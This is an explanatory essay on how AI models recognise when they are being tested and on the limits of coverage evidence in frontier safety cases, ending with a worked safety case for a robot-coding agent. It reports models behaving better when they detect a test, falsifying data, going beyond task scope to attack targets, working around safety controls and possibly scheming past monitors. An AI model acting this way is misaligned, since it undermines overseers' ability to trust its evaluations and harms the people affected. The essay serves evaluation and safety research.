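| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's environments | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's behaviour audit | Internal activity | 35% |
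| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behaviour audit | Internal activity | 43% |

The three settings aren't comparable, but within each one the newer model recognized tests more often. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. It rarely misbehaved. In one task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model recognized tests so often and Apollo had so little time for testing.

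Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access. When the rules didn't mention the internet, the model went beyond the intended scope and attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly excluded the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, the model often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the test exaggerates the danger. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond the intended scope.

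### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by changing whether the model believes it is being tested and keeping everything else the same. Counting how often it recognises tests doesn't measure this effect.

The simplest way to let a model know it is being tested is to tell it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, which peralice calls very tentative, and the line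 may have worked partly as a hint about how to behave. Even so, a tester who included the line would have reported about a fifth of the rate found without it.

The opposite instruction can work too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model trained to produce a marker in its output when it treats a prompt as a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

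Developers with access to a model's internals can also use activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's hidden states while it runs. According to Hua's summary, Anthropic found that suppressing directions linked to tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes increased misaligned responses. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes a finding that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying the model, but had limited effects on other evaluations.

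Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggest. Or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it notices a suspicious request, in which case suppressing the thought damages an ability it would still have in deployment. If the second explanation is right, steering overestimates the gap between the model's behaviour in tests and in deployment.

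Researchers also disagree about why a model might change its behaviour when it recognises a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering one open model towards sycophancy increased its recognition of tests about as much as steering it towards scheming. A model that changes its behaviour in a test may therefore be trying to meet the researchers' expectations, with no plan to deceive them. The motive matters for predicting what the model will do later, but in either case its behaviour in the tests no longer represents its behaviour in use, so the coverage argument fails.

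*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that average test scores alone can't reveal the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment. For example, two models could have identical test records, each with a 99% pass rate, while one behaves acceptably in 99% of real conversations and the other in only 80%. No analysis of those records could tell the two models apart.

With some assumptions, a developer can estimate how large the gap might be. Suppose that a model recognizes a share a of its tests and never fails those, and that it never mistakes real use for a test. If it fails in a share m of all tests, its failure rate in real use is

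m / (1 − a)

provided that the unrecognized tests are otherwise typical of real use. A measured rate of 0.6% with 40% recognition implies a real rate of 1%. With 99% recognition, the same measured rate implies 60%. The correction is modest while the model misses most tests but becomes enormous once it misses few of them. If it recognizes every test, the formula gives no answer at all.

On OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI kept only the tasks on which neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from Astra recognising the tests, but some models recognise tests without mentioning it, so the remaining tasks may include some that were recognised.

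### Four ways to strengthen the evidence

More realistic tests address the fourth condition directly by making it harder for the model to distinguish tests from use. Testers can replay real conversations, but agents also need realistic tool responses. To check its simulator, OpenAI showed a judge the simulated and original versions of a task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulation 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Yet Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. Realistic tests also don't help reveal a rare trigger or a prompt that an attacker has yet to invent.

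Realistic tests can also cause harm. AISI used to give models real internet access in its cyber tests. In 9 of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows this access by default. Without it, testers have to use simulations to study how a model treats real targets, and the model may recognise them as simulations.

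Reading a model's internal states can reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so, and steering can show whether that recognition affects its behaviour. Together these methods could supply the quantities missing from the correction above, but they are imprecise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that the effects of steering vary between models and that strong steering can damage general performance. According to the commentary on Opus 4.6, steering reduced the model's stated recognition but had much less effect on its unstated recognition. Cheema argues that Anthropic's latest system card reports how often recognition influenced a choice but gives little idea of the direction or size of the change. For deliberately planted triggers, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that inspection can't be guaranteed to work every time.

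After release, developers can watch the behaviour they care about instead of inferring it from tests. Monitoring covers attackers' prompts, triggers that someone uses, and conversations that the model takes to be real. OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, by monitoring internal use, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

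Monitoring still depends on the third condition, because something has to recognise a bad output. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less reliably than that of earlier models, which weakens monitors that rely on it. A monitor that cannot block actions finds failures only after they happen. That may be enough for common, minor problems, but not when a single use of a trigger causes irreversible harm.

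Limiting access reduces the number and variety of people who can search for failures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. If a developer knows who the users are and caps their attempts, it can make a claim about attacks within those limits, and a sample of those users' requests is more likely to remain representative. The claim depends on the limits holding, and a stolen account or a copy of the weights could remove them. Limiting access also leaves the model unchanged, so an approved user could still type a hidden trigger, and the model could still behave differently when it detects no sign of a test.

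## What coverage evidence does in safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, rarely put a coverage percentage in a safety case. Their arguments still depend on lists of threats, test tasks and monitored activity, and each list may be incomplete.

### The first templates

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, ask developers to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. They illustrate four kinds of argument with a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk (inability), may be in jail (control) or may choose not to steal it (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference).

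In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that models with open-ended uses are particularly difficult because it is "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually. Like Khlaaf, they suggest that developers could instead argue that a model is safe in specific applications. The paper's sketch of a safety case covers general release, but it considers only catastrophes that depend on certain dangerous capabilities.

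Feakins and colleagues note that two major international reports, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, draw on both of these papers to define safety cases. Both papers predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments.

### The inability argument

In the version by Clymer and colleagues, a red team first lists the ways in which a model, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them. The team then designs "proxy tasks", safe stand-ins that the model should be able to do if it could cause the catastrophe. For a biological weapon, the task might be to answer more than half of a set of technical questions correctly. If the model still fails after being fine-tuned on examples of success, the team concludes that it can't cause the catastrophe.

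*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this to cyberattacks. Each threat combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps someone with technical skills but no security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver searches a practice system for a hidden string of text. The model fails the safety test if it raises that person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

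The template makes several assumptions explicit, and most of them are claims about coverage.

| Assumption | Coverage claim? | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack is either conventional or novel | Yes | True by definition |
| The chosen threats include the easiest attacks | Yes | Earlier research, outside experts |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks would fail at the real attack | Partly, because the tasks must include the steps that matter | Experiments with people, expert opinion |
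| The chosen ways of running the tests are enough | Yes | Expert opinion |
| The tests draw out as much of the model's ability as the threat requires | Not directly | Fine-tuning, records of the testing, outside review |
| A test can understate the model's ability only if testers try too little or the model underperforms on purpose | Yes | None |

The list in the first assumption is complete because any attack that isn't conventional counts as novel. But it isn't very useful, because testers can't write tasks for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the novel category contains no tests. For those attacks, the template relies instead on monitoring after release, with plans to revise the safety case or take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur faster than a developer can respond.

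Under the template, testers also don't have to examine every conventional attack. They can assume that a model that can't help with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones. This is a form of the uniformity assumption, because testers use a few results to judge many untested threats. The assumption fails if the model's abilities are uneven. A model might write poor phishing emails but be excellent at finding flaws in code, or be useless to a beginner but save an expert months of work. Testers may also not know which attacks are easiest, because governments keep some methods secret.

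Fine-tuning has a similar limitation. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model might be able to do a task by a method that isn't in the training examples.

They also concede that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors". They ask the red team to show that it is about as good as real attackers at finding these vectors, and the developer to show a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous tasks. A large margin can make up for gaps in the list of threat vectors. For example, a model that can't write a working 20-line program is unlikely to be able to carry out the cyberattacks the testers missed.

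The margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument as potentially strong but say it scales poorly to more powerful models. Cybersecurity already provides an example. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5 found a meaningful leap in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic held it back from general release. *RSP Evaluations*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic had already begun to put less weight on capability thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the concrete tests, so those tests could no longer show that it lacked an ability.

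### Risk reports and unlisted pathways

Anthropic bases the arguments in its risk reports about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, on a list of pathways to harm. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) claimed to have strong reassurance against pathways that would require Claude Opus 4 to work reliably for a long time without being detected. It judged that the report also applied to Claude Opus 4.1, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

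Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discusses eight numbered pathways, the last of which is sabotaging decisions within major governments. It then has a section of about a page called "Other pathways."

By August, the unlisted pathways had their own term in a formula. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, explains that Anthropic divides the expected harm into three parts:

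total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

Stating the second term separately is an improvement because it lets readers see that the risk from unlisted pathways would remain even if all eight listed risks were eliminated. But no one can test a pathway that hasn't been identified. According to the commentary, Anthropic's argument that this term is low amounts to having thought carefully and found no more pathways.

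The argument about the listed pathways also relies on an inability claim. Anthropic treats the absence of any evidence of severe hidden misalignment so far as evidence that there is none, because it considers its models unlikely to be able to evade all its oversight. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 similarly claims that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. If this claim is wrong, all the clean results become less reassuring.

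METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. This record of public use is useful evidence, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

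Monitoring adds another coverage claim. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that many would occur in monitored activity, and that staff would detect at least one and respond. This argument depends on which activity is unmonitored, as well as how much. Suppose monitors cover 90% of a model's activity and detect half of the harmful attempts within it. If attempts are spread evenly across all activity, each has a 45% chance of detection, and the chance of detecting at least one of five independent attempts is about 95%. If all five occur in the unmonitored 10%, the chance is zero.

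Anthropic's coverage gaps affected some users and systems more than others. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's retrospective monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computing clusters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that exchanges with contractors ran without bioweapon filters for 11 months. The share of all traffic that passed through the filters would not have revealed that one group of users was left out.

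The wording of a coverage claim can also exaggerate what testers did. Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it corrected the report to say that red teams had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

### Gaps as defeaters

Outside reviewers can challenge a developer's safety claim by finding one important threat the developer did not consider, without estimating what share of the threats it did consider.

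METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic's argument about automated AI research leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Testing more thoroughly for full automation wouldn't answer this objection. Anthropic would have to add the intermediate case and explain why its risk is acceptable.

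Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a more detailed example. It concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

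In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers looked for routes to severe harm that don't require such stealth. They cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after faulty code it had released sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes.

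Both cases were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would escape detection. But the CrowdStrike case shows that a single change can pass ordinary checks and cause severe harm, and that this doesn't require exceptional skill at hiding it. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. To answer the defeater, DeepMind would have to show that its model has no access to systems where one bad change could do that much damage, or that other controls would stop such a change.

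To judge how strongly the test results support the claim, the reviewers also compared how likely those results would be if Gemini lacked the ability and if it had it. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 99% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail 5% of the time, someone who began undecided should become about 95% confident that the ability is absent. If it would fail half the time, perhaps because the tests differ from real work, confidence should rise to about 66%. The reviewers give no such numbers for Gemini because the estimates would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that it performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities relevant to deployment.

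### Safety engineering and official guidance

Feakins and colleagues judge these safety cases by the standards of traditional safety engineering. They object to the reliance on tests at the point of release and to how the arguments are built. In the cyber template, for example, the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence such as monitoring plans, with no argument for why this evidence is enough.

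Feakins and colleagues would have developers start by identifying hazards and keep a log of them throughout the model's life. The developer would try to eliminate each hazard, reduce those it can't eliminate, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. This could begin before training, with decisions about what data to use. They argue that the record of safety cases in other industries gives no reason to use safety cases for AI if developers borrow the term but none of the methods.

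These methods could provide evidence that doesn't depend on testers having thought of the right prompt. Removing dangerous material from the training data, for instance, might prevent some failures that no test would have found. But a hazard log can be incomplete too. In the paper's illustrative example, the top claim is that a model does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the argument examines two hazards: weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals. A real case with that claim would need many more branches and a reason to believe that none was missing. The authors acknowledge that it isn't yet clear which hazardous events a developer should identify.

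There are also good reasons to adapt traditional methods before applying them to frontier models. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases over fixed rules partly because experts have little confidence in which precautions would work, and rules can quickly become outdated. Feakins and colleagues accept that mathematical proof and many quantitative methods may not transfer. Ordinary risk assessment is also hard to apply when the harm is human extinction, because even a tiny probability can seem to make the risk infinite. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

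McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting a method called HAZOP, in which engineers use prompt words to imagine how a function could go wrong. "Omission" means the system fails to do something it should, and "commission" means it does something it shouldn't. Other prompts include "too much" and "other than". The method is easier to apply when a model has a specific job, because engineers can say what counts as a deviation. How to apply it to a general-purpose model is still a research question.

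Official guidance calls for broad evaluation but doesn't define how much is enough. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other serious risks and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in their evaluations. These requirements allow for the possibility that a fixed list is incomplete, but the code sets no coverage percentage.

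In the US, NIST has a framework for assessing AI risks that, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, combines model testing, red teaming, trials in realistic conditions and assessments of long-term impact. A developer who uses all four is more likely to catch problems that one method alone would miss, but could still overlook an important way the model is used.

### A safety case for a coding agent

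A narrower deployment makes the list more manageable. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write code for the robots. They find that such a company would benefit from having a safety case for the underlying model to build on, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one. The company therefore has to gather much of the evidence itself. The simplified case below is for a similar company and uses invented numbers.

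The agent proposes changes to the software that controls a robot arm. Automated tests and a human engineer check every change before the company installs it. The company lists 12 kinds of task, such as fixing a bug or making a routine faster, and divides the software into five parts, which gives 60 cells. It gives the agent ten tasks in each cell and finds no dangerous changes in the 600 results. The first draft of the top claim is:

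> The coding agent is safe to use on the robot's software, because its tests covered 100% of its tasks.

Reviewers raise five defeaters:

- **The list may be incomplete.** Records from a trial show that engineers also ask the agent to update code libraries written by other companies, which is a 13th kind of task.
- **Behaviour may vary within a cell.** Ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.
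- **The checks may miss dangerous changes.** When the company plants 50 of them, the automated tests and engineers catch 45.
- **Real use may differ from the tests.** The agent may read a file that contains hostile instructions, or it may recognize the tests and behave differently.
- **The evidence may expire.** The model's developer may update it. Also, as Barrett and colleagues note for their fictional company, unsafe code may already be in products that customers have bought by the time anyone detects it.

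The 13th kind of task adds five cells, so coverage falls from 100% to 92%. For each untested cell, the company must now test it, prevent the agent from doing that task there, rely on another control, or have a named person accept the risk. If the company blocks library updates in three parts of the software and tests them in the other two, the list has 62 cells, all covered, and the safety case also needs evidence that the block works.

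The HAZOP prompts can reveal gaps inside cells that already count as covered. The agent might rewrite a routine but leave out the check that stops the arm near a person (omission), or add a feature that nobody requested (commission). It might set the arm's speed too high (too much) or edit the wrong file (other than). The company adds tests for all of these and narrows its claim:

> The agent makes no dangerous changes when it does any of the 62 listed kinds of work.

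A few more tests per cell can't support this claim either, so the company makes a claim about the failure rate instead of claiming "no dangerous changes". It randomly samples 3,000 of the requests engineers made during the trial, and its checks find no dangerous changes. By the rule of three, fewer than 1 in 1,000 trial requests lead to a dangerous change that the checks would catch.

Some dangerous changes may have passed the checks. Catching 45 of the 50 planted changes is compatible with missing as many as 20%, or one for every four caught. Changes that are dangerous and pass the checks could therefore make up as many as 1 in 4,000. Each of these two estimates has 95% confidence, so the company can have at least 90% confidence that both hold. The claim becomes:

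> With at least 90% confidence, no more than 1 in 4,000 changes made by this version of the agent will both be dangerous and pass our checks, for requests like those in the trial.

The evidence supports this if the planted changes were as hard to detect as real ones. But at 1,000 changes a month, up to three dangerous changes a year could still go undetected, which is too many for a robot that could crush someone's hand.

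The company therefore adds a force limiter, a simple separate device that cuts the arm's power when it presses too hard. The agent has no access to the limiter. The final claim is:

> No change the agent writes can keep the arm pressing on a person with more than the permitted force, as long as the limiter works and the agent cannot alter it.

Like the online shop's claim about refunds, this one doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds even if the model gets hostile instructions, recognizes that it is being tested or is updated. The company can support it with conventional tests of the limiter, including code coverage, and with tests of the access controls. But the claim applies to only one hazard. If the arm could also drop a heavy load on someone, the company would need another control, or someone would have to accept the risk that the 1 in 4,000 figure leaves. The 62 cells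 can stay in the safety case as evidence that the company tested every kind of task it knew about.
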